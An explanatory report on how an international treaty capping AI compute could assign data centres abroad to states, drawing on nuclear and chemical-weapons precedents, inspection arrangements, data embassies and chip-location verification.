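Export rules let a government restrict other countries' compute without limiting its own. A treaty would have to restrict the countries that sign it too, and people outside government have drafted several. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would cap the computation used to train any single AI system. A training run over the limit would be illegal in both Texas and Abu Dhabi, so nobody would have to decide which country's total it counted toward.

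The most detailed recent draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

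MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s is very low. BIS's threshold for remote access is almost 50 times higher, and just one of Indosat's 32 racks in Jakarta would exceed MIRI's by a factor of about ten. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who wanted to break the ban in a reasonable time would need many more chips and would then have a cluster that should have been declared, which helps explain why the threshold is so low.

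The threshold works less well for the lower limit. The same 16 chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so a small company could use equipment it did not have to declare for a run that needed supervision. MIRI's researchers describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study. They suggest that such details might stay outside the main agreement, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the specifics of inspections to each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. That would make it easier to lower the thresholds when better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

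MIRI's requirement to declare facilities resembles START I's requirement to list bases more than START I's ban on foreign bases. An undeclared cluster would violate MIRI's agreement even in the developer's home country, just as an unlisted bomber base violated START I even on Soviet soil. A declared cluster in a foreign country could be lawful as long as the host had joined and accepted monitoring. The hypothetical cluster outside Lisbon has a Dutch owner, an American operator and a Japanese tenant. If all four governments were parties, they would only have to settle who filed the declaration.

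A cluster in a country outside the agreement is a much bigger problem, because one such country with enough chips could undo the ban. MIRI's draft would restrict chip sales to non-parties. As a last resort, it would also let parties sabotage or destroy AI hardware in any state pursuing superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar threat, but MIRI would write it into an agreement in advance.

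Stopping sales would not affect chips that had already arrived. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi have room for about 64,000 chips, equivalent to perhaps 140,000 H100s. Fully equipped, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft would allow for a whole training run, in about five hours. If the United States and China joined the treaty and the Emirates did not, the United States could order OpenAI to stop using the site and could withhold spare parts and replacement chips. But it could not send inspectors inside without the Emirates' consent, and if an Emirati company owned the chips, it could go on training models with them for years.

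## Which state answers for a data centre on foreign soil

International law separates the right to make a rule from the right to enforce it on another country's soil, which is why Washington could give OpenAI orders about the Abu Dhabi site but could not inspect it. Several governments can have a right to regulate the same site, and none of them has to answer for it unless it has agreed to. Negotiators have faced similar problems over uranium, chemical weapons and the missiles the Soviet Union left behind in 1991. A cap on AI compute would make the problem worse, because one large site can put a country over its limit, and its government would then have a strong reason to argue that the site belongs to another country.

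### Grounds for regulating

A state's jurisdiction is its lawful power to make and enforce rules. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, traces the two basic grounds for jurisdiction to the territory and population that every state has.

A state can regulate everyone and everything on its territory, including foreign companies, so the Emirates can license, tax or close the Abu Dhabi campus no matter who owns the chips.

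A state can also regulate its nationals wherever they are, including companies. Many common-law countries determine a company's nationality by where it is incorporated, and many civil-law countries by where it has its seat. Some governments also claim companies that their nationals control, but this link is weaker. In the Barcelona Traction case (1970), the International Court of Justice would not let Belgium bring a claim over the treatment of a company that was incorporated in Canada and did business in Spain, even though most of its shareholders were Belgian. The case was about who may defend a company rather than who may regulate it, but it suggests that G42 would need more than American shareholders before other governments had to accept it as American.

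Under the effects doctrine, a state can sometimes regulate acts abroad that cause harm at home. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and killed eight people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and the international court of the day upheld its right to do so. Governments disagree much more about applying the doctrine to economic effects and to information, because almost anything online has effects everywhere. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo, an American company, to take steps to prevent sales of Nazi merchandise through its auction site, although the servers were in the United States. By the same reasoning, South Korea could prosecute people who used a model running in Osaka to attack hospitals in Seoul. Its case against a company that had only trained the model would be much weaker, since training alone has not yet harmed anybody.

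The protective principle covers foreigners who attack a state's functions from abroad, such as by counterfeiting its currency or lying to its officials. Oxman adds that a government could invoke it against online espionage or sabotage. Using it against a rival's training run, on the ground that powerful AI threatens national security, would stretch it far beyond these cases.

These grounds overlap. Portugal could regulate the hypothetical cluster outside Lisbon because it stands on Portuguese soil, and the Netherlands, the United States and Japan could each regulate its own company. But the right to regulate does not make a state responsible for what a private company does. Under general international law, a state is responsible only if it directs or controls the company, or if the company is exercising governmental powers. Parties to a compute treaty would have to accept that responsibility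 expressly, since private companies own most of the chips.

### Enforcing a rule on another state's soil

The *Lotus* judgment is also usually cited for the limits on enforcement. The International Law Commission's *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), a study by the United Nations' expert body on international law, quotes the court's rule that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". The exception is when the other state consents. After Israeli agents seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960 without Argentina's consent, the Security Council asked Israel to make reparation to Argentina, but Israel kept Eichmann and tried him.

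A government that wants to stop its own company's work abroad acts at home. It can fine the company, prosecute its executives when they are in the country, or seize its local assets. This works well against a firm like Microsoft, which has most of its business and staff in the United States, but badly against a firm with little left to lose in its home state.

A government's position is weaker still when it tries to control foreign companies through the goods they bought. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its export controls to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies, to keep equipment from reaching a Soviet gas pipeline. The International Law Commission records that the European Community called the measures "unacceptable under international law" because they regulated the conduct of non-American companies outside the United States. The administration lifted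 the controls that November. Other governments have passed blocking statutes, which forbid their companies to comply with foreign laws of this kind. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies is open to the same objection when applied to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia.

A home state and a host state can also give a company opposite orders. Suppose Washington tells an American operator to switch off a cluster in the Gulf, and the host state makes doing so a crime because local hospitals run on the same machines. According to the International Law Commission, courts have developed a rule that they should not punish a company for conduct that local law required. A host state could use that rule to protect a cluster by passing a law against closing it.

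### Uranium and chemical weapons held abroad

Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections meant to show that none of their nuclear material is going into bombs. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, the model for these agreements, covers a state's civilian nuclear work "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". This wording is deliberately broad. If a foreign company ran a fuel plant in Brazil, Brazil would have to put the uranium under safeguards because the plant was on its territory. Brazil would also be responsible for uranium that its own nuclear agency kept in a leased building overseas, because it controlled the activity.

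This wording can fit more than one state at once, so the IAEA added a rule for shipments. The exporting state remains responsible until the importing state takes over, at a moment the two governments agree on and no later than the material's arrival. A state is not responsible merely because the material passes through its territory or travels on its ship or aircraft.

The exporter must normally give two weeks' notice before it prepares a large shipment. The threshold is one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights uranium by how close it is to bomb material. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A shipment of 25 kilograms at 20% enrichment counts as one effective kilogram (25 × 0.2²), while the same weight at 5% counts as about 0.06. A compute treaty could similarly weight chips by performance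 and exempt shipments below a set size from reporting.

The handover rule would work for shipments of chips. If a supplier sent 5,000 chips from Taiwan to Jakarta through Singapore, Taiwan would count them until delivery and Indonesia would count them afterwards. Singapore would never have to count them. The rule would not help with rented chips, because they can be used from abroad, whereas uranium is used where it is located. A developer in Shanghai can take over a cluster in Jakarta from a developer in California without any chips crossing a border, so nothing would trigger a handover.

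The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and run by the OPCW, puts duties on both the owner of a weapon and the state where it lies. The OPCW's *Article III* requires each party to declare any chemical weapons it "owns or possesses" and any in a place "under its jurisdiction or control". If another state keeps its own weapons at a site it controls on a party's territory, such as a military base, the host must report them too. The OPCW's *Declarations*, part of the convention's annex on verification, requires the host to arrange with the other state for the full inventory to be filed, or explain why it cannot do so.

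The host's duty to report is useful when the owner has not joined the treaty. If a non-party stored shells at a base it ran in Poland, Poland would still have to report them and try to get the details. The Emirati example in the last section is the reverse, with the companies' home state inside the treaty and the host outside. Declarations from both states would help there too, since if one failed to report a site, the other could still do so.

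Under Article I, as reprinted by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, each party also undertakes to destroy all chemical weapons it abandoned on another party's territory. Japan has spent many years destroying, at its own expense, munitions that its army left in China in 1945. China did not become responsible for destroying them just because they were on its soil.

Two governments can declare the same shell under the Chemical Weapons Convention without causing a problem, because the limit is zero and the shell must be destroyed either way. Under a cap of 10 GW, counting one data centre twice could put two compliant countries in violation. The convention is therefore a good model for declaring data centres, but a poor one for counting their capacity towards a cap.

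The convention's rules for private conduct are narrower. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do. It must also extend its criminal law to prohibited acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". A natural person is a human being, so the clause leaves out companies. A German chemist who made nerve agent in a country outside the convention would commit a crime under German law, but the convention does not require Germany to punish a German company that did the same there.

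An AI treaty with the same clause could cover engineers who went abroad to carry out a forbidden training run. It would also need to cover companies, since a company can hire a different engineer. Some human-rights and anti-terrorism treaties go further and oblige each party to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on its territory, regardless of nationality. Under such a rule, engineers who carried out a forbidden run in a non-party state would risk prosecution or extradition if they visited any state that had joined.

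All of this depends on national laws, and many governments are slow to pass them. The OPCW (2024) found that 128 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 parties had legislation covering all the initial measures. Another 36 had covered some of them, and 29 had either passed no legislation or not reported any. The convention had been in force for 27 years by then, and it bans weapons that hardly any government wants to defend. Parties to a compute treaty would have to pass laws restricting some of their most valuable companies, which could make them slower still.

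### Soviet missiles in four countries

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, much of its arsenal was outside Russia. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* estimates that there were 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, 1,410 in Kazakhstan and 100 in Belarus. Five months earlier, the US and Soviet presidents had signed START I, which banned basing strategic arms outside national territory. If Russia alone had taken the Soviet Union's place in the treaty, the missiles in Ukraine would have been Russian weapons on foreign soil.

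The negotiators considered making Russia and the United States the only parties, with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as "basing countries", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, which reprints the American government's commentary. The three objected that this would not properly recognise their independence. But making them full parties might imply that they owned and controlled nuclear weapons, when everyone wanted them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without any.

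In the Lisbon Protocol, signed with the United States on 23 May 1992, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took on the Soviet Union's obligations under the START treaty. The protocol also redefined the Soviet Union's "national territory" as "the combined national territories" of the four states, so they could comply with the treaty's ban on basing strategic weapons abroad without moving any missiles.

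The Soviet ceilings applied to the four states together, with no individual quotas. The United States had a right to ten warhead inspections a year, any number of which could take place in any of the four. The successor states had to divide the reductions and the costs among themselves. Later that year, in the US State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*, the parties let any of the four authorise another to represent it at the treaty's commission.

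In legally binding letters to President Bush, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to remove all nuclear weapons within seven years. They used letters because they would not accept a protocol that singled them out while Russia kept its arsenal. The American commentary reconciled their position with the Non-Proliferation Treaty by stating that the "mere presence of strategic offensive arms does not constitute ownership or control". According to the commentary, a promise by Russia to seek another state's agreement before using nuclear weapons did not give that state control either. The last of the warheads had gone to Russia by November 1996.

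A compute treaty could borrow the idea of combined territory from the 1992 Lisbon Protocol, under which four successor states shared the Soviet Union's START limits. The United States and the Emirates might share one ceiling, so outsiders would not need to know whether a cluster in Abu Dhabi was American or Emirati. Rivals would reasonably worry that a party could enlarge its pool by recruiting allies with their own allowances. That worry hardly arose in 1992, because the pool replaced a single country and three of its four members were giving up all their nuclear weapons.

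The American view of vetoes can also be applied to data centres. The Emirates could cut the power to the Abu Dhabi campus at any time, but on the reasoning of 1992, being able to stop the cluster from being used is different from controlling it. Another state might be the one that could put it to work.

### Five attribution rules and one data centre

An attribution rule decides which state's total a cluster counts towards. There are five obvious candidates, one for each connection a state can have with the site:

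- **Host rule:** the state where the cluster stands.
- **Owner rule:** the home state of the company that owns the chips.
- **Operator rule:** the home state of the company that runs the site day to day.
- **Tenant rule:** the home states of the companies that rent computing time, in proportion to what they rent.
- **Chip exporter rule:** the home state of the company that sold the chips.

Suppose states A and B have joined a treaty that caps each at 10 GW. A has 9.5 GW at home and B has 9.7. A 1 GW site then opens in state C, which has not joined. A company from C owns the site and its chips, and a company from A runs it. A lab from A rents 60% of the capacity and a lab from B rents the other 40%. The chips came from a company in A.

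| Rule | Who counts the 1 GW | A's total (GW) | B's total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Nobody, since C has no cap | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Owner | Nobody, since C has no cap | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Operator | A | 10.5 | 9.7 |
| Tenant | A for 0.6 and B for 0.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Chip exporter | A | 10.5 | 9.7 |

Depending on the rule, the same building leaves both states within their limits, puts A half a gigawatt over, or puts each of them slightly over, and a state over its limit has to shut something down. A would argue for the host or owner rule, and B would accept any rule except the tenant rule. Between them they have only 0.8 GW of unused allowance, so no rule that counts the whole site against the two states could keep both within their limits.

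Under the host and owner rules, any party could escape its cap by renting compute in a country that had not joined. Both rules would work much better if C were a party with its own cap. The host rule also has an advantage over the owner rule, because a building cannot change its location, while a company can quickly sell its chips to a shell company.

The operator rule is almost as easy to avoid. The A company could hand staffing and access control to a firm from C, and A's total would fall from 10.5 to 9.5 GW while the same two labs went on training the same models. The rule's advantage is that the operator usually knows more than anyone else about what is installed and who is using it.

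The tenant rule comes closest to the purpose of a cap, because tenants are the companies that benefit from the computing. It is also the hardest to check, because a tenant can rent through an intermediary, as happened with the cluster near Osaka, and can leave within weeks. The treaty would also have to set the period for measuring a tenant's share. If the A lab rented the whole site for three months and then nothing for nine, its average over the year would be 0.25 GW. A would report 9.75 GW and appear to comply, although it had used 10.5 GW for long enough to complete a very large training run. Counting the highest use in any month would prevent this.

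The chip exporter rule fails if parties apply it consistently. If B had bought all its chips from the A company, B's total would be zero and A's would be 9.5 + 9.7 + 1, or 20.2 GW. A would then answer for its rival's entire stock. It is also unclear who exports a chip that a Californian company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes. The rule makes sense only as a fallback, or as a duty to report sales.

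A state should preferably answer only for sites it can do something about, and the five connections differ a good deal in this respect. C can cut the power and is the only state that could close the site for good, but it is also the only one with no obligation to do so. A can order its company to shut the site down, although C might then bring in another operator. B can order its lab to leave, but that would free 40% of the chips for somebody else. The chip seller's home state can withhold spare parts and the next generation of chips, but this would take effect slowly.

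### Counting a site once

Negotiators who could not agree on one rule might combine several. If the treaty applied both the operator rule and the tenant rule, A would count 1 GW as the operator's home state and 0.6 GW as a tenant's, bringing its total to 11.1 GW. B would count 0.4 GW, bringing its total to 10.1 GW. Together they would report 2 GW for a 1 GW site. If the treaty also barred each state from counting the same chips twice, A's total would fall to 10.5 GW, but the two states would still report 1.4 GW for the site.

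A compute treaty that copied the phrase "under its jurisdiction or control" without a tie-break rule would cause this overcounting. A has jurisdiction over the operator and one lab, and B has jurisdiction over the other lab. The treaty would also have to settle whether A "controls" a site because a private company from A runs it, a question nuclear negotiators seldom faced. Some governments might want the overcounting, since it would make a gigawatt abroad count for more than a gigawatt at home and so discourage offshore compute. They would do better to agree openly on a higher count for offshore compute, because an accidental one would depend on how many nationalities were involved.

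Tax treaties address a related problem, in which two states can each have a good claim to tax the same company. Oxman notes that governments have concluded many treaties to avoid double taxation. They had to agree on an order of priority, but not on whose claim was better in principle.

For compute, the host state could be the first choice to count a site, if it has joined the treaty, has a cap and accepts inspection. If it has not joined, each tenant's home state would count the share that the tenant rents. The operator's home state would count the rest, including idle chips and any capacity whose real user the operator cannot identify. If the operator's home state is also outside the treaty, the owner's home state would count that remainder. The chip seller's home state would report the seller's sales but count none of the compute. As with uranium, a state counting a site would keep counting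 it until another state accepted responsibility for it in writing.

In the worked case, this order puts both A and B at 10.1 GW, so each has to cut 0.1 GW. Suppose B's lab then hides behind a shell company in C. If A's operator cannot show who the customer is, the 0.4 GW counts toward A's total, which rises to 10.5 GW while B's falls to 9.7 GW. A would then have a strong reason to make its operator identify the customer. The arrangement penalises a government that has some power to end the secrecy, though it also gives B a reason to help its lab hide.

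If C joined with a cap of 2 GW, the site would count towards C's total, and A and B would drop back to 9.5 and 9.7 GW without anyone changing how they used it. B might complain that C was A's ally and that 60% of the site still served A's lab. Soviet negotiators made much the same complaint about American bombers in England. The parties would have to address this when they set C's cap, since no attribution rule can make an ally's allowance neutral.

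All the governments concerned could declare a site, as the owner and host of a chemical weapon do, and it would still be counted once if the totals used only one declaration per site. If C declared 1 GW and A's operator declared 0.7 GW for the same site, inspectors would know to check it.

### Data embassies

The host rule assumes that the state where a building stands has full authority over it. A few governments have begun to give up some of that authority by hosting data embassies. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines a data embassy as a data centre in one country under the legal jurisdiction and control of another party, usually a foreign state.

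Estonia opened the first data embassy in Luxembourg. Its government runs most public services online and wanted copies of essential data that would survive the loss of its servers at home. Estonia could have argued that the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations already protected a room of servers, but nobody knew whether a court would agree. Laura Kask, who worked on the project for Estonia, said in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017) that her country "didn’t want to be the first to go to court".

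Luxembourg and Estonia signed an agreement in June 2017 under which Luxembourg leases Estonia the premises for an e-embassy and accepts that they are "inviolable and thus exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution". No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval. Monaco opened a similar e-embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

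Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, described the arrangement to Euronews (2019) as "our territory, our jurisdiction". "Our territory" is an overstatement. An ordinary embassy stands on the host's territory, and its inviolability only stops the host from enforcing its laws inside. The same seems true here, since Luxembourg leased Estonia a room and gave up no land. Under a treaty that defined territory by sovereignty, as START I did, the servers would count as Luxembourg's, while under one that used the words "under its jurisdiction", they could count as Estonia's. The difference would matter little for a single room of backup servers.

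Saudi Arabia has proposed a similar arrangement on a scale large enough to matter. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The draft describes three kinds of hub. In a Private Hub, a foreign government, the "Guest Country", would be the sole operator, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). In an Extended Hub, a company would run the site under shared oversight. In a Virtual Hub, a Saudi-approved provider would host foreign customers' systems under the law of each customer's home country, according to TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Hub Law*.

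If C in the worked case had such a law, and the treaty attributed each site to the state whose law governed it, the type of hub could change A's and B's totals. As a Private Hub with state A as the guest, the site would bring A to 10.5 GW. As a Virtual Hub, it would follow A's law for 60% of its capacity and B's for 40%, so both states would have 10.1 GW, as under the tenant rule. C could therefore move 0.4 GW from A's total to B's by relicensing the site from a Private Hub to a Virtual Hub. A treaty could prevent this by providing that an agreement between a host and a guest changes which state a site counts towards only if the other parties accept it.

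Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that some analysts expected embassy status to help Saudi Arabia obtain chips that American export controls kept out. Embassy status alone seems unlikely to do this, because the chips would still have to be shipped to Riyadh or Dammam and the US government would decide whether to license them.

The draft has not become law, as far as anyone has reported. Consultation closed in May 2025, and Introl, in *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, expected a final version in early 2026, to take effect 60 days after official publication. The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), though this is a blog and only modest evidence. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (July 2026) lists new Saudi AI and data policies but does not include the hub law.

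If the law passes with protections like Luxembourg's, inspecting a hub under a treaty would require the consent of both the host state and the guest state. Saudi Arabia, as host, could join the treaty, declare the building and report its power supply, but it could not let inspectors in without the guest's consent.

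## Inspecting data centres in a host country

From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's weapons in third countries. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Hundreds of those missiles were based in European countries that were not parties to the treaty, so the two governments needed the hosts' permission to verify compliance there.

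### How seven host states gave their consent

The INF Treaty gave each party the right to inspect the other's sites in "basing countries", its term for the host states, but it could not bind the hosts. The United States therefore signed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany in Brussels on 11 December 1987. In this agreement, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed as *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991), the five governments allowed Soviet inspections on their territory and promised to help the United States meet its obligations. They took on no other duties under the treaty, and their own laws still applied to anyone who entered.

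The Soviet Union signed a similar agreement with East Germany and Czechoslovakia on the same day. The East German law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, published the text as *Abkommen zwischen der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik, der Union der Sozialistischen Sowjetrepubliken* (1989).

The hosts also gave their consent directly to the inspecting power. Britain exchanged notes with the Soviet Union on 21 December, according to Hansard (1988). Belgium did so in February, and its government asked parliament to approve both the notes and the Brussels agreement, according to papers of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (1988). East Germany and Czechoslovakia had exchanged notes with the United States by 5 January, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988). Each host had promised both superpowers that it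 would allow inspections, so a quarrel with the missiles' owner would not by itself have released it from its promise to the inspecting power.

Under the Brussels agreement, the United States "remains fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for its facilities in the five countries. If Belgian officials had held up a Soviet team at Brussels airport, Moscow would have complained to Washington. The agreement with East Germany and Czechoslovakia has no equivalent sentence, but this probably mattered little, because the Soviet Union was a party to the INF Treaty and its two allies were not.

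In return, the United States needed its hosts' consent to propose or accept any amendment to the inspection rules that directly affected them. The Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989) shows that the Soviet Union also needed its hosts' consent before accepting such an amendment.

### What the inspectors could do

Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* sets out the tight timetable for short-notice inspections. A Soviet team bound for Britain had to give the United States at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival. The United States told Britain at once, and Britain had 90 minutes to clear the aircraft after hearing that the Soviets had filed a flight plan. Between 4 and 24 hours after landing, the team named the site it wanted to see. The United States then had an hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving that site, and the team had to reach it within nine hours. Up to ten inspectors could stay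 for 24 hours, or 32 hours if their escorts agreed.

The inspectors could search the whole declared site, including any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. They could take measurements and use radiation detectors, but their escorts took the photographs. They had much the same immunity from arrest as diplomats.

American officials escorted the inspectors, and the host could nominate some of the escorts. British ministers told parliament that Britain would escort the Soviet inspectors throughout their stay (Hansard, 1988). A host could reject an inspector who had a criminal record there or whom it had once expelled. It could also examine the team's equipment, choose the route to the site and have an inspector who broke the rules removed from the list of inspectors.

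The inspectors and escorts wrote a factual report, and the two governments decided from it whether anyone had violated the treaty. Disputes went to the Special Verification Commission, a body of the two parties in which the host countries had no seat.

By November 1990 the Soviet Union had carried out eight inspections in Britain during five visits, according to Hansard (1990). Richter reports that the German armed forces recorded 74 inspections at 12 sites in Germany between 1989 and 1998. Six of those sites had been American and six Soviet, so after unification German officers escorted teams from both sides. Worldwide, the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out more than 630 inspections by the end of May 1991.

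The treaty limited how many short-notice inspections a host country could face. Each power could make 20 a year at first, and the treaty text in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* allowed no more than half of them in any one host country. Britain could therefore have faced up to ten a year, but had only five between October 1988 and May 1990.

Inspectors could visit only declared sites. In Britain these were the American facilities at two air bases, Greenham Common and Molesworth. If Soviet satellites had photographed a suspicious launcher at a third British base, the inspectors would have had no right to go there.

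Most of the sites were also military bases, where no private owner could object. The closest parallel to a data centre was a workshop at the aircraft company SABCA's plant in Belgium, where the United States had its cruise missiles repaired. Soviet inspectors visited the workshop after the United States declared it closed in 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This suggests that private ownership of a site need not prevent inspection, although the missiles belonged to the US government.

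### The same steps for a cluster

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap their AI compute, and China wants to inspect a 50,000-chip cluster outside Lisbon that the treaty counts towards the American total. The cluster has a Dutch owner, an American operator and a Japanese tenant, but Portugal, the Netherlands and Japan are not parties to the treaty. Under the model of the 1987 INF Treaty, Portugal would sign an agreement with the United States and exchange notes with China, and the United States would be accountable to China for the site.

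| Step | Who must agree | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the country | Portugal | China cannot lawfully inspect, and complains to the United States |
| Declaration of the site | The United States, using the operator's data | China can challenge the omission with satellite images |
| Count of chips and power | The Dutch owner and the American operator | Portugal can compel them under its own law |
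| Access to records | The operator, and the tenant if its contract promises secrecy | The United States can order the operator to comply, if Portuguese law allows |
| Check on the work being done | The Japanese tenant | The operator can suspend its service |

A refusal by Portugal to admit inspectors would do the most damage. The Brussels agreement ran for a fixed 13 years and had no withdrawal clause, but it was between close allies, and a country hosting AI compute might change its mind after an election or a quarrel with the United States. The treaty could count a site closed to inspectors at the full capacity of its power supply, and require the United States to order the site's operator out within a set period. Neither step would shut the site down. The United States would have more influence before the chips arrived, so it should refuse to license their export until Portugal had signed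 an inspection agreement.

A private owner's refusal is easier to deal with, at least in principle. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 under which officials first ask a company for consent and, if it refuses, apply to a court for a warrant. Portugal could pass a similar law for data centres. The owner could alter records during the delay, but it would struggle to hide the hardware, because the cluster fills 6,250 servers at eight chips each, and each server weighs more than 100 kilograms.

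The declaration would list the building's address and floor plan, the model and serial number of every chip, the maximum power supply, and the companies involved. Draft treaties such as MIRI's already require some kind of declaration.

Inspectors could open a random sample of the servers instead of every one. If 1% of the 6,250 servers held something other than what the operator had declared, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But a sample drawn from the declared servers would miss any that the operator left off the list, and to find those, inspectors would have to walk through the building and measure its power use.

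If the chips were H100s, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking, all 50,000 would need 70 megawatts. If the meter read 90 megawatts, the extra 20 could power about 14,000 undeclared chips. A reading of 70 would be weaker evidence of honesty, because the operator could have idled some declared chips that day and run hidden ones instead.

Tenants' secrets are harder to protect from inspectors than military secrets were under the INF Treaty. INF inspectors looked only into spaces that could hold a missile or its equipment, which kept them out of filing cabinets and small rooms. In a data centre, inspectors would be looking for chips, which fit into a cupboard, and the same machines hold a tenant's most valuable property, its model weights. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a factory under a challenge inspection cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers.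 If a cluster did the same, inspectors could still count its chips but would learn nothing about the work done on them.

To count chips, inspectors need little more than serial numbers, a power meter and a floor plan, and the tenant has little reason to object. Inspections affect the tenant's interests mainly when inspectors ask for records or want to examine the computing work.

### What outsiders can check

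China could learn a good deal about the Lisbon site without Portugal's permission. Satellite images show the size of the halls, the substation and the cooling units. An analyst who counted 40 cooling units, each able to remove 2.5 megawatts of heat, could conclude that the site can run at most about 100 megawatts of equipment. Infrared images can show roughly how many of the units are working.

Satellites can detect large campuses but not small clusters. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 500 H100s need only 0.7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft would allow without a declaration need about 22 kilowatts, and no satellite could pick them out in an office building. Electricity bills might reveal a medium-sized site, but the grid company and the host government hold the bills, so outsiders would still need consent to see them.

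Customs records show where chips were sent but not where they are now, so they are most useful for checking the totals that data centres declare. If exporters reported sending 60,000 chips to a country whose sites had declared 50,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 10,000 but not where to look for them.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips to see whether buyers diverted them to China. Trackers may help with a suspicious shipment, but they provide no information about a chip once someone has unpacked it, and a treaty could hardly rely on devices planted in secret.

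### Locating a chip by its reply time

A chip with a built-in secret key can help prove its location. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The landmark then checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

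Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply arrives 1 millisecond after the request was sent, the signal has travelled out and back in that time, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away. It is usually closer, since cables take detours and the equipment needs time to respond. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

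If a company declares a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 1.2 milliseconds, the chip is within 120 kilometres of the landmark. It cannot be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. But it could be in Singapore or on the Indonesian island of Batam instead of in Johor. An American official could therefore use the method to confirm that the chip was not in China, but not to determine which of the three countries should count it under a treaty.

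A slower connection makes the estimate of a chip's location less precise. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, so a treaty would need landmarks close to the main host countries. A chip that is switched off, in storage or cut off from the internet for security cannot reply. The parties would need a rule for chips that do not reply, or at least something like START I's duty to discuss doubtful cases.

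The most serious attack is to copy the key. With a copy, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to sign the replies and run the real chip in Shenzhen. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract similar keys from up-to-date Intel server processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which anyone holding a smuggled chip has.

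Companies already use parts of this technology. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google tracked the location of AI chips in its own data centres, and in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software and shown it privately. Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location by timing its replies to Nvidia's servers, and would be available first on Blackwell chips. Because installation would be optional, smugglers would not use it, though honest cloud companies might well do so.

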